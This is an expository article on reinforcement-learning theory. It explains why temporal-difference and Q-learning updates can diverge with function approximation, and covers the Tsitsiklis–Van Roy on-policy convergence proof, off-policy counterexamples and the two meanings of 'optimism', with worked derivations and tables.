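# Why temporal-difference learning can diverge with function approximation, and how maximisation and optimism affect it

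## Values, bootstrapped updates and the greedy maximum

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Its temporal-difference methods estimate the long-run value of a situation by correcting one estimate towards another. In chess, for example, they move the estimated value of a position towards the estimated value of the position one move later. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in his dissertation in the 1980s, also uses such corrections to learn how to act. When the agent stores a separate estimate for every situation, the estimates converge to the correct values under mild conditions. Most problems of interest have far too many situations for that, so practitioners use a function approximator, a rule with relatively few parameters that assigns a value to every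 situation. The same corrections can then make the estimates grow without limit, even when the correct value of every situation is zero.

### Values and the two Bellman equations

The usual model of the agent's world is a Markov decision process. It consists of states s, actions a, a reward r for each action in each state, probabilities for the next state s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities for s′ depend only on the current state and action, not on what came before. A policy π is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of all later rewards, each discounted by its distance in time:

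r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The state value V^π(s) is the expected return from s when the agent follows π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from s when the agent first takes action a and then follows π. Q∗(s, a) is the highest action value that any policy achieves. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

Both kinds of value satisfy a recursive equation that looks only one step ahead. For a fixed policy, with the action drawn from π, the Bellman equation is

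V^π(s) = E[ r + γV^π(s′) ].

For the best achievable values, a maximum over the next action b takes the place of the policy:

Q∗(s, a) = E[ r + γ max_b Q∗(s′, b) ].

The greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest current estimate, is optimal when the estimates equal Q∗. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) state in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* that if every estimate is within ε of Q∗, the greedy policy can still lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 allows a loss of 20 out of a possible 100.

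Now take any guess at the values, right or wrong, and put it into the right-hand side of a Bellman equation. The result is a new guess, the backup of the old one. Write T^π for the backup with a fixed policy and T for the backup with the maximum. For any two guesses,

|(T^π V₁)(s) − (T^π V₂)(s)| = γ |E[ V₁(s′) − V₂(s′) ]| ≤ γ max |V₁ − V₂|,

because the rewards cancel and an average of differences cannot exceed the largest one. The version with the maximum needs one more fact, that two maxima differ by no more than the largest difference between the things compared:

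|(TQ₁)(s, a) − (TQ₂)(s, a)| ≤ γ E[ max_b |Q₁(s′, b) − Q₂(s′, b)| ] ≤ γ max |Q₁ − Q₂|.

If the second guess is the true values, which a backup leaves unchanged, the inequalities imply that each backup multiplies the largest error by at most γ. This property is called contraction in the maximum norm, which measures a set of errors by the largest one. Repeated backups therefore converge from any starting point, though slowly when γ is near 1. At γ = 0.99, the bound on the error takes 69 backups to halve. Backups that take the maximum over actions contract just as well as those that average over a fixed policy, so any trouble the maximum causes later must come from combining it with something else.

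### Learning from single transitions

A backup requires the transition probabilities, and an agent in an unfamiliar environment does not have them. It has only its experience, one transition at a time: state s, action a, reward r, next state s′. Temporal-difference methods put the observed transition in place of the expectation and move the old estimate a fraction α, the step size, towards the result. Three of these methods recur throughout the subject. With a table they are:

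TD(0): V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

SARSA: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

TD(0) evaluates a given policy. SARSA is named after the sequence s, a, r, s′, a′, where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error, and the part of it before the minus sign is the target. All three targets use a current estimate, which is called bootstrapping. The alternative, the Monte Carlo method, is to wait for the whole return and use that as the target. This avoids relying on other estimates but gives noisier targets.

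Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses a small example to show how bootstrapping spreads value backwards. Three cells stand in a row, and the only reward is 1 for leaving at the far end. With γ = 0.9, α = 1 and all estimates starting at zero, the first successful episode changes only the last cell's value for the forward action, which becomes 1. In the second episode the middle cell's value becomes 0.9, and in the third the first cell's becomes 0.81. Each of these earlier cells is updated from the next cell's estimate, so errors can spread backwards in the same way.

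The one-symbol difference between SARSA and Q-learning determines which policy each learns about. Singh and colleagues, following the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, call an algorithm off-policy if it may update its values using hypothetical actions, ones the agent did not take. Q-learning is off-policy in this sense because its target assumes the next action with the highest estimated value, even if the behaviour policy, the rule that generates the data, picks another. SARSA is on-policy because it learns about the policy that generates the data, including its exploratory moves. The distinction also applies to evaluation, where TD(0) is on-policy if the transitions come from the policy being evaluated and off-policy otherwise.

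With a table, off-policy learning is safe. Q-learning converges to Q∗ with probability 1 if the agent goes on trying every action in every state for ever and the step sizes shrink suitably, which normally means

Σ α = ∞ and Σ α² < ∞.

The first condition lets the estimates move as far as they need to from a bad starting point, and the second makes the effect of noise from random transitions shrink to zero. The behaviour policy doesn't have to be good, and can even choose actions at random throughout, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state.

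*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) proves a version of tabular Q-learning's convergence to Q∗ in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem assumes a fixed behaviour policy under which every state-action pair can be reached from every other and visits do not follow a fixed cycle. The step size at time t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1, where the lower limit is an artefact of the proof technique. All state-action pairs share this schedule, as they mostly do in practice, whereas earlier proofs often gave each pair its own step size, which shrank with the number of visits to that pair. Tabular SARSA also converges to Q∗, but unlike Q-learning it requires the agent's policy to become greedy in the limit while the agent keeps exploring forever.

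### Shared parameters and a moving target

The simplest function approximator is linear. Each state has a fixed list of numbers, its features φ(s), and its value is the weighted sum φ(s)·θ, where θ is the list of parameters to learn. For action values the features are φ(s, a). The three updates become:

TD(0): θ ← θ + α [ r + γφ(s′)·θ − φ(s)·θ ] φ(s)

SARSA: θ ← θ + α [ r + γφ(s′, a′)·θ − φ(s, a)·θ ] φ(s, a)

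Q-learning: θ ← θ + α [ r + γ max_b φ(s′, b)·θ − φ(s, a)·θ ] φ(s, a)

A table is the special case in which every state or state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 there and 0 elsewhere. With any other features, a correction at one state also changes the values of other states, possibly including the next state, whose value the target depends on.

These rules look like gradient descent, the standard way of training a model, in which each step moves the parameters in the direction that most reduces an error. They are not quite that. Write δ for the temporal-difference error in TD(0). Gradient descent on ½δ² would change θ by

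αδ [ φ(s) − γφ(s′) ],

whereas TD(0) changes it by αδφ(s). The missing term is the effect of θ on the target. One can say that TD(0) holds the target still for the length of one step, and for that step it does descend a squared error. But the step itself alters the target, so the next one descends a different error. Murphy uses the common name for this, a semi-gradient.

*Convergence and Divergence in Standard and Averaging Reinforcement Learning* (Wiering, 2004) gives a one-parameter example of the effect. It has two states, with features 0.5 and 1. All rewards are zero, so the correct parameter is θ = 0. From the state with feature 0.5, the agent can stay or move to the other state, where the episode ends. The target always uses the higher of the two states' estimated values. Let γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and θ = 2. The first state then has the value 1.0 and the target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, an error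 of 0.8. The update raises θ to 2.2. This raises the value to 1.1, closer to the old target, but it also raises the target to 1.98, so the error grows to 0.88.

Could the updates be descending some other, less obvious error? For a fixed policy, the average TD(0) update has the form α(b − Aθ), with

A = E[ φ(s) (φ(s) − γφ(s′))ᵀ ].

The expected update is generally not the gradient of any function, because the matrix A would then have to be symmetric. The form of the rule therefore does not guarantee that any quantity will fall during learning. Any proof of stability has to rely on the properties of A, which depend on the sampling distribution, that is, on how often each state is updated. The behaviour policy affects this distribution, so its choice can affect stability, although it is harmless with a table. The contraction argument does not guarantee stability either. A backup still shrinks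 the largest error, but the features usually cannot represent the result, and the nearest function they can represent may have a larger worst error than before the backup. Linear TD(0) has nevertheless been proved to converge with on-policy data.

### Four ways for estimates to be wrong

Divergence means that the parameters and the value estimates grow without bound. Wiering's example does this if the agent explores enough. Each update in the first state adds 0.5α(γ − 0.5)θ to a positive θ, and the single update at the end of the episode subtracts αθ. With h updates in the first state per episode, θ grows on average whenever

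h > 1/(0.5γ − 0.25),

which is 5 for γ = 0.9. Wiering gives the agent ten actions, only one of which leads to the end, so an agent that acts at random stays for ten updates on average and θ increases from episode to episode. On-policy learning does not diverge here. It makes the increasing update only when the agent really moves to the second state, and the correction there more than cancels it.

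Estimates can also exceed any achievable return without growing forever, which is called soft divergence. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can have a discounted return above 100, but a neural network's estimates might climb to 400 and stay there. An experimenter who checks only for infinite values will miss this.

When estimates oscillate, they stay bounded but never settle. This happens easily when the policy depends on the estimates. For example, data gathered while "left" looks better may push the estimate for "right" above it, and data gathered while "right" looks better may do the reverse. The greedy policy then flips back and forth, and the parameters follow it. Shrinking the step size does not always stop this. In *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, Mehta and Meyn (2026) study a form of linear Q-learning whose parameters provably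 stay bounded. With one parameter the estimates converge, but with two the theory does not rule out that they end up circling on a closed orbit.

Overestimation bias has a statistical cause and can occur without a function approximator. The expected maximum of several noisy estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values, and usually larger. In an example that Murphy takes from Sutton and Barto, an agent can go right and finish with a reward of 0, or go left to a state with many actions, each with a mean reward of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. After a few tries, some of those actions will have given high rewards by luck. Q-learning values going left by the highest of these estimates, so going left looks profitable even though it is the worse choice. The estimates in the table still converge, because the luck averages out with more data. Q-learning can therefore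 overestimate without diverging, and a large overestimate on a training curve is not by itself evidence of instability.

### Two meanings of "optimism"

The word "optimism" has two unrelated uses in this literature. The older one concerns values. An agent that has tried an action only a few times cannot know that it is bad, so the designer deliberately keeps the action's estimated value above its likely true value until the agent has more data. Belomestny and colleagues describe optimistic exploration as deliberate extra exploration to gather information that is useful in the long run. The simplest form is to start with high estimates. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the designer can set every entry of the value table to 100. Any action with a reward below 1 then falls slightly below 100 when the agent tries it, and the greedy policy turns to the actions it has not tried yet. Another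 form adds an exploration bonus to the reward or the value of rarely tried actions. Optimistic values resemble overestimates in size and direction, but the designer chose them, and they are meant to fall as data accumulate.

The newer use concerns the data. Meyn (2023), in *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism*, calls training "optimistic" when the behaviour policy stays close to the current greedy policy; nobody raises any value. The opposite is "oblivious" training, in which the behaviour policy ignores the current estimates altogether. "Near-greedy training" is a less confusing name. In the version that Mehta and Meyn analyse, restated for rewards in place of their costs, the agent picks an action from a fixed distribution with a small probability ε. Otherwise it picks action a with probability proportional to

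exp( κQ(s, a) / √(1 + ‖θ‖²) ),

where a large κ makes the choice nearly greedy and ‖θ‖ is the length of the parameter vector. The square root matters for stability. If θ grows tenfold, so do the values, but the divisor grows by nearly the same factor once θ is large, and the action probabilities hardly change.

The two kinds of optimism can favour different actions. High initial values lead the agent to try actions it knows little about, while near-greedy training keeps most of the data on actions that already look good. Both can also occur together, since an agent may act greedily on values that include a bonus.

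## What is proved when the data come from the policy being evaluated

Linear TD(0) converges with on-policy data even though its updates are not gradient descent on any fixed error. The standard proof is in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (1997). Earlier evidence looked contradictory. Most convergence proofs covered only tables, and although Peter Dayan had shown a weak form of convergence for linear approximators, several papers had given examples in which the estimates diverged. Richard Sutton noticed that the diverging examples all used a separate rule to choose which states to update, instead of following the agent from state to state. He pointed out to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that one of their earlier counterexamples would disappear if the states came from a real trajectory, and their theorem explains why.

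### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem covers a family of methods called TD(λ), with λ between 0 and 1. TD(0) corrects only the state that the agent has just left. TD(λ) also corrects the states before it, with a weight that shrinks by a factor γλ for each step back. To do this it keeps a running sum of past features, the eligibility vector z:

z ← γλz + φ(s)

θ ← θ + α [ r + γφ(s′)·θ − φ(s)·θ ] z

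With λ = 0, this is TD(0). With λ = 1, the corrections reach all the way back, so the method in effect learns from whole returns, as Monte Carlo methods do.

For a finite number of states, the conditions are:

- The data form one endless trajectory under a fixed policy. Under that policy the agent can get from every state to every other, and its visits do not follow a fixed cycle. Each state s then takes up a fixed long-run share d(s) > 0 of the time steps. These shares make up the stationary distribution.
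- The features are linearly independent, so no feature is a weighted sum of the others.
- The designer fixes the step sizes in advance. They never increase, and they satisfy the same two conditions as with a table.

Under these conditions, θ converges with probability 1 to the same limit θ∗ from any initial value. The theorem also extends to infinitely many states if the rewards and features have finite variance under d and the effect of the agent's starting state fades quickly enough.

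The bans on cycles and redundant features are conveniences, and matter far less than the fixed policy and the trajectory. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy say that the ban on cycles is not essential to any part of their proof, and that redundant features can be removed. Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025) prove in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that on-policy TD still converges when redundant features are kept. Many parameter vectors then give the same values, and the limit of the average update depends on where θ started.

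### One norm for the backup and the projection

Write V_θ(s) for φ(s)·θ and Π for projection, which replaces any value function by the closest one that the features can represent. For λ = 0, the limit solves the projected Bellman equation

V_θ∗ = Π T^π V_θ∗.

Applying the backup to the limit and then projecting the result gives the limit again. The proof must show that this combined operation is a contraction.

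The maximum norm does not work here, because projection can increase the largest error. Suppose two states share a single feature, equal to 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, and a backup gives both states the value 1. The least-squares fit with equal weights is θ = 0.6, which gives the values 0.6 and 1.2, so projection raises the largest value from 1 to 1.2.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy instead weight each state by how often the agent visits it:

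‖V‖² = Σ d(s) V(s)².

This is the mean square of V along the trajectory. They define "closest" in the projection by the same norm. The part of V that projection removes is then at right angles to everything the features can represent, so Pythagoras' theorem applies:

‖V‖² = ‖ΠV‖² + ‖V − ΠV‖².

Hence ‖ΠV‖ ≤ ‖V‖, and projection never expands this norm. So far d could be any set of positive weights.

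The backup is where the choice of weights matters. Let (PV)(s) be the expected value of V(s′) when the agent steps from s under the policy. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, which is a case of Jensen's inequality, so

‖PV‖² = Σ d(s) (E[ V(s′) | s ])² ≤ Σ d(s) E[ V(s′)² | s ] = Σ d(s′) V(s′)² = ‖V‖².

The second equality uses the on-policy assumption. If s has the distribution d and the agent takes one step under its policy, then s′ also has the distribution d, because d gives the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state when it keeps following that policy.

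Now put the two facts together. The rewards cancel in the difference between two backups, which leaves

‖ΠT^πV₁ − ΠT^πV₂‖ ≤ γ ‖P(V₁ − V₂)‖ ≤ γ ‖V₁ − V₂‖.

Backup followed by projection is therefore a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point. Repeating the combined operation from any starting function converges to that point, as Tsitsiklis and Van Roy point out in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, a shorter account of the same work.

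### From the contraction to the parameters

TD(0) never carries out a full backup or a full projection. It takes small, noisy steps whose average is α(b − Aθ), with A = E[ φ(s)(φ(s) − γφ(s′))ᵀ ]. At the limit the average step is zero, so b = Aθ∗, and elsewhere it equals

−αA(θ − θ∗).

This step points towards θ∗ if the matrix −A is negative definite, which means that xᵀAx > 0 for every nonzero vector x. To check this, let v(s) = φ(s)·x. Then

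xᵀAx = E[ v(s)² ] − γE[ v(s)v(s′) ].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second expectation is at most the square root of E[ v(s)² ] times E[ v(s′)² ]. On-policy, s and s′ have the same distribution, so both of these equal ‖v‖², and

xᵀAx ≥ (1 − γ)‖v‖².

The right-hand side is positive because independent features make v nonzero in at least one state, and the agent visits every state.

The squared distance from θ to θ∗ therefore falls on average during learning, at least while the steps are small. *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Bhandari, Russo and Singal, 2018) uses this to treat TD(0) much like gradient descent on a quadratic error. The guarantee comes from the sampling distribution, since the algebra above would fail at the Cauchy–Schwarz step if v² were larger on average at s′ than at s.

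The proof must still go from the average step to the noisy one. For this, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy use a general theorem about noisy iterations with shrinking steps. The theorem requires the influence of the starting state to fade fast enough, and in a finite process it fades at a geometric rate. Zhang argues that proofs of this type are easy to get wrong and lists published ones with serious errors. His computer-checked work also covers linear TD(0), with the same step sizes as for tabular Q-learning. Unlike the 1997 proof, it works directly with the squared distance to θ∗, but both proofs depend on the same matrix being negative definite.

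The 1997 theorem gives no rate of convergence. Bhandari and colleagues explicitly bound the error after a finite number of steps. Their bound for a single trajectory applies to a modified algorithm that projects θ back onto a fixed ball whenever an update takes it outside, and the bound is looser when the process takes longer to approach its stationary distribution.

### How far the limit can be from the true values

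The projection ΠV^π is the best the features can do, but it is generally not where TD(λ) ends up. The theorem bounds the difference:

‖V_θ∗ − V^π‖ ≤ [ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) ] ‖ΠV^π − V^π‖.

For λ = 0, the bound follows from the contraction. The distance from V_θ∗ to V^π is at most the distance from V_θ∗ to ΠV^π plus the distance from ΠV^π to V^π. Since V_θ∗ = ΠT^πV_θ∗ and ΠV^π = ΠT^πV^π, the first distance is at most γ‖V_θ∗ − V^π‖. Moving that term to the left gives the factor 1/(1 − γ). For larger λ, the one-step backup is replaced by an average of backups over one, two, three and more steps, with weights (1 − λ), (1 − λ)λ, (1 − λ)λ² and so on. Longer backups depend less on the current estimates, so the average contracts by γ(1 − λ)/(1 − λγ) instead of γ.

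With γ = 0.9, the factor is 10 for λ = 0 and 1 for λ = 1. If the best fit has a root-mean-square error of 1, TD(0) could converge to a solution with an error of up to 10, while TD(1) converges to the best fit.

The figure of 10 is too pessimistic. A footnote in the 1997 paper credits V. Papavassiliou with a better factor,

(1 − λγ) / √[ (1 − γ)(1 + γ − 2λγ) ].

It comes from using Pythagoras' theorem where the derivation above simply adds two distances. For λ = 0 it reduces to 1/√(1 − γ²).

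| λ | Factor in the theorem, γ = 0.9 | Improved factor, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.29 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At γ = 0.99 the improvement for TD(0) is larger still, from 100 to about 7.1.

Mou, Pananjady and Wainwright (2020), in *Optimal oracle inequalities for solving projected fixed-point equations*, show that the improved factor for λ = 0 is the best possible in the worst case, up to a constant. Their lower bound applies to any estimator that learns from n independent transitions, when the number of states is at least of the order of n². The factor is much smaller in many particular problems. It is large when the features change slowly from one step to the next in some direction, and smaller when a typical step changes them a lot.

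If the features can represent V^π exactly, the right-hand side of the bound is zero and TD(λ) finds the true values for every λ. Otherwise the bound depends on how closely the features can approximate V^π, which the theorem does not guarantee. The bound also applies to an average error, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it. If the agent visits a state once in 10,000 steps and its value there is wrong by 100, that state adds only 100²/10,000 = 1 to the mean squared error. A root-mean-square error of 1 is therefore compatible with an error of 100 in a rarely visited state. Such errors matter when improving the policy, because the loss of a greedy policy depends on the largest error, and the new policy may visit those states often.

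The bound also does not determine which λ to use. It is smallest at λ = 1, but Tsitsiklis and Van Roy cite experiments in which smaller values of λ often led to considerably faster learning, and they do not resolve the trade-off.

### The policy has to stay fixed

Everything above assumes a fixed policy, but a greedy policy changes with the estimates. Each change in the policy alters P and d, which in turn alters the projection, the matrix A and the limit θ∗. The target of the updates then depends on θ in a way the proof does not cover.

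Tsitsiklis and Van Roy acknowledge this limit. Their theorem applies once the policy settles, but they note that in some examples the policy never settles. So although SARSA is on-policy in the usual sense, the theorem does not cover it when its policy keeps changing in response to its estimates. Zhang expects that a computer-checked proof for linear SARSA, or for linear Q-learning with a changing behaviour policy, would need a major overhaul of his method.

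### The step that fails under other sampling

Suppose now that the policy is fixed but the states to update come from some other distribution q. The next state still follows the policy being evaluated. Projection now uses the weights q, and it still does not expand the norm with those weights. Jensen's inequality still holds as well. What fails is the equality after it. If s has the distribution q, then s′ has some other distribution q′, and all that remains is

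‖PV‖² ≤ Σ q′(s′) V(s′)²,

with the norm on the left weighted by q. If q′ puts more weight than q on states where V is large, the backup can expand the norm by more than γ shrinks it.

Scherrer (2010), in *Should one compute the Temporal Difference fix point*, analyses a small case with the same features, 1 and 2, as above. The first state always leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. When both states are sampled equally, the function with values 1 and 2 has a mean square of 2.5. Its expected value one step ahead is 2 from either state, so the mean square rises to 4. Here the matrix A is a single number, 2.5 − 3γ, which is zero at γ = 5/6 and negative for larger γ. If the agent followed its policy, it would spend all its time in the second state, and A would be 4(1 − γ), which is positive for every γ < 1.

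When γ is just below 5/6, the updates still converge, but to a poor approximation. Suppose γ = 0.83 and the reward is 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. The true values are 1 and 0, and the best fit is θ = 0.2. The solution of the projected Bellman equation is θ = 1/(5 − 6γ) = 50, which gives the values 50 and 100. As γ rises towards 5/6, the ratio of this error to the best possible error grows without limit. The error bound can therefore fail under off-policy sampling even when the updates converge. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also prove that off-policy sampling can make linear TD(0) diverge, and they give an example in which a nonlinear approximator diverges even on-policy.

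The failure requires bootstrapping. For λ = 1, the average update is true gradient descent on a squared error weighted by the sampling distribution, so changing that distribution changes which states the fit favours but does not threaten convergence. For λ < 1, the safe course is to sample states from d. The proof would still work if the agent drew states independently from d, but d is usually unknown, so the practical way to sample from it is to follow the policy.

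Negative definiteness is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Wu and colleagues give exact conditions for the average TD(0) update to converge under any sampling distribution. When A is invertible, the update converges for some constant step size if and only if every eigenvalue μ of A has a positive real part. It then converges for exactly the step sizes between 0 and the smallest value of 2Re(μ)/|μ|². In Scherrer's example with γ = 0.5, A is 1 and the update converges for any positive step size below 2. With γ = 0.9, A is −0.2 and no positive step size makes the update converge.

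### How much off-policy sampling a small γ allows

The difficulty vanishes as γ approaches zero, because the term with s′ vanishes. It is harder to say in general how small γ must be, but *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (Overmars, Goseling and Boucherie, 2025) gives an explicit answer for reversible Markov chains. A Markov chain, the random sequence of states that a fixed policy produces, is reversible if in the long run it moves from state i to state j as often as from j to i. Random walks on a line or on a network with undirected links are standard examples.

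Their result compares two reversible chains with the same possible transitions. One belongs to the policy being evaluated and has transition probabilities p_ij, and the other supplies the states to update and has probabilities p̂_ij. For each pair of linked states, take the ratio p_ij/p_ji, which measures how strongly the chain drifts from i towards j. If the corresponding ratios in the two chains never differ by more than a factor c, then off-policy TD(0) with independent features and suitable step sizes converges with probability 1 whenever

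γ < 2/(c + 1).

The on-policy case is c = 1, where the condition is just γ < 1.

The reason is close to the on-policy argument. Reversibility lets one show that q′(s) ≤ c·q(s) for every state, so one step under the evaluated policy can raise a state's share of the weight by at most a factor c. Since v(s)v(s′) is at most the average of v(s)² and v(s′)²,

xᵀAx ≥ [ 1 − γ(1 + c)/2 ] ‖v‖²,

and the bracket is positive under the stated condition. (Overmars and colleagues reach the same condition through a different property of the matrix.) Using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality here, as in the on-policy case, gives the slightly more generous condition γ < 1/√c.

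Both versions are strict for long horizons. With γ = 0.9 the published condition requires c below about 1.22, and with γ = 0.99 below about 1.02, so the two chains must have nearly the same drift everywhere. Knowing more about the chain can extend the guarantee to larger γ. Suppose the evaluated policy walks along a line, going right with probability 1/3 and left with probability 2/3, while the sampling chain goes either way with equal probability. Then c = 2, and the general condition allows γ up to 0.67. Overmars and colleagues derive a special result for such walks that allows γ up to 0.86. In their numerical experiments, A often remained negative definite (in their sign convention) well beyond the proven limits, so a γ above the bound does not imply divergence.

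The evaluated chain need not be reversible, as long as every transition it can make is also possible in the other direction. This condition still excludes many problems, such as chess, where no move undoes a capture. The analysis also assumes that each update uses a next state drawn from the evaluated policy. A simulator can provide such states, but data recorded from another policy generally cannot, unless the updates are reweighted to correct for the difference in actions.

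## Counterexamples with a fixed policy and no maximum

Scherrer's two-state chain, where equal sampling makes TD(0) unstable for γ above 5/6, appeared earlier in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996). Tsitsiklis and Van Roy used it to show that estimates can grow without limit even when the approximator can represent the true values exactly. This failure is worse than the one in an earlier example by Dimitri Bertsekas, where a similar method converges to a poor approximation although a good one exists. The agent has no choice of action in the two-state chain, so the divergence cannot come from a maximum over actions or from a changing policy.

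### Two states and one parameter

State 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself, and their estimated values are θ and 2θ. In this version every reward is zero, so θ = 0 gives both values exactly.

The 1996 paper does not use small, noisy steps. It backs up both states in full and then chooses the new parameter θ′ by least squares. Since both states lead to state 2, both targets are 2γθ, and θ′ minimises

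(θ′ − 2γθ)² + (2θ′ − 2γθ)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5θ′ = 6γθ, so

θ(t + 1) = (6γ/5) θ(t).

For γ above 5/6 the factor exceeds 1, and θ grows from any starting point except zero. With γ = 0.9 and θ = 1 at the start:

| Iteration | θ (value of state 1) | 2θ (value of state 2) | Target for both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 1.800 |
| 1 | 1.080 | 2.160 | 1.944 |
| 2 | 1.166 | 2.333 | 2.100 |
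| 3 | 1.260 | 2.519 | 2.267 |
| 10 | 2.159 | 4.318 | 3.886 |
| 50 | 46.9 | 93.8 | 84.4 |
| 100 | 2,200 | 4,400 | 3,960 |

In every row the target is 0.9 times the larger value, so the backup contracts. But the least-squares fit sets the value of state 2 to 1.2 times the target, so the net factor is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08.

If both features were 1, the fitted value would be the average of the two targets, which cannot exceed the larger one, and θ would shrink by a factor of γ each time. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove in the same paper that grouping states, with one shared value per group, cannot cause divergence, however the designer samples the states within a group. The example therefore diverges because its feature extrapolates, raising the value of state 2 by twice as much as that of state 1.

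### How often each state is updated

The incremental version, TD(0), shows the effect of sampling more clearly. An update in state 1 changes θ by α(2γ − 1)θ, and an update in state 2 changes it by −4α(1 − γ)θ. With γ = 0.9, these changes are +0.8αθ and −0.4αθ, so stability requires at least two updates in state 2 for each one in state 1.

In general, if a share p of the updates goes to state 1, the average update is −αAθ with

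A = 4(1 − γ) − p(3 − 2γ).

The expected θ diverges when A is negative, that is, when

p > 4(1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ).

| γ | Share of updates in state 1 above which θ diverges |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 |
| 5/6 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 |

For γ of 0.5 or less, no choice of p makes θ diverge. For γ near 1, θ diverges unless nearly all the updates are at state 2, because the error there, 2(1 − γ)θ, is so small that each update moves θ only slightly towards zero.

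When A is negative, no constant step size prevents divergence, and shrinking the steps only slows the growth. With γ = 0.9, equal sampling and α = 1/t at step t, the expected θ grows roughly as t^0.2. It is about 17 times its starting value after a million updates, so the divergence could easily go unnoticed in a short experiment.

Sutton pointed out that this counterexample disappears on a real trajectory, where p would tend to zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) notes that updating the two states equally often gives state 2 fewer updates than on-policy sampling would, even though it may look balanced.

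Resetting the agent can cause the same problem. Let γ = 0.99, and let the designer put the agent back in state 1 after every ten transitions without learning from the reset itself. Each round then has one update that adds 0.98αθ and nine that each subtract 0.04αθ. For small α the net change is +0.62αθ, so θ diverges although every transition follows the policy under evaluation. If the designer instead treats the reset as a real transition from state 2 to state 1, the last update of the round has the target 0.99θ and subtracts 2.02αθ, and θ converges. (The values then describe a slightly different process, one that includes the resets.)

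The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* treat the transition from state 1 to state 2 as a fragment of a larger problem to explain why on-policy data limit such growth. A transition can raise θ only because the next state has a higher estimated value. An on-policy agent must then also leave that next state, and the update there lowers θ unless the following state has a still higher value. The values cannot keep rising from state to state forever. Off-policy, the agent may leave state 2 by an action that the evaluated policy would never take. Importance sampling, the usual correction for off-policy data, multiplies each update by the ratio of the action's probability under the evaluated policy to its probability under the behaviour policy. That ratio is zero here, so the agent makes no update in state 2, p is 1 and θ diverges for every γ above 0.5.

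Importance sampling with a ratio for the current action alone therefore solves only part of the problem. It corrects the target for the difference in actions but does not change how often the agent visits each state. The slides call correcting the targets the easy problem and correcting the distribution of updates the hard one.

### No sampling distribution is safe for every chain

No fixed way of choosing states, such as picking them all equally often, prevents divergence on every problem. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove this in their 1997 paper with a converse to the convergence theorem. For any sampling distribution q over two or more states and any γ strictly between 5/6 and 1, there are a Markov chain and a linear approximator that satisfy the theorem's conditions on the chain and the features, but for which the expected θ grows without bound when the designer samples states from q.

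The proof builds on the two-state example. Number the states so that q(1) is positive and at least as large as q(2). Whatever the current state, draw the next one from the same distribution d, which is then also the stationary distribution. Choose d so that every state has positive probability and

d(2) > 5/(6γ).

This is possible only if γ is above 5/6. All rewards are zero, and the single feature is 1 in state 1, 2 in state 2 and 0 everywhere else. Its average in the next state is m = d(1) + 2d(2), so γm is greater than 5/3. The average update is then a positive multiple of θ:

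−A = q(1)(γm − 1) + 2q(2)(γm − 2) > (2/3)[ q(1) − q(2) ] ≥ 0.

For example, let γ = 0.9, and suppose the chain spends 5% of its time in state 1 and 95% in state 2. If we sample the two states equally, −A = 0.13 and θ grows. If we sample them as often as the chain visits them, −A = −0.43 and θ shrinks to zero.

The theorem is about the expected value of θ, which could grow because of a few extreme runs. But in this construction individual runs also diverge, unless an update sets θ to exactly zero. Each update multiplies θ by a random factor, so log |θ| drifts upwards by about −αA per step. The step sizes sum to infinity, so the total drift is unbounded, while the condition Σ α² < ∞ keeps the accumulated noise finite.

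In the shorter account, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy put the result more strongly: for any q that differs from d, some chain with stationary distribution d and some linear approximator diverge. This version fixes d in advance, and it needs γ close enough to 1, where "close enough" depends on how far q is from d. To see why it holds, draw the next state from d again. Let the feature be 1 + ε in one state that q samples too rarely and 1 in all the others. At γ = 1,

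−A = ε[ d(s) − q(s) ] + terms of order ε²,

where s is the undersampled state. This is positive for small ε, and it stays positive for γ slightly below 1. If the agent visits two states 40% and 60% of the time and the designer samples them equally, the features 1 and 1.25 give divergence for γ above about 0.9904. A small mismatch is thus dangerous only with a long horizon. This agrees with the bound of Overmars and colleagues, which allows less and less difference between the two chains as γ approaches 1.

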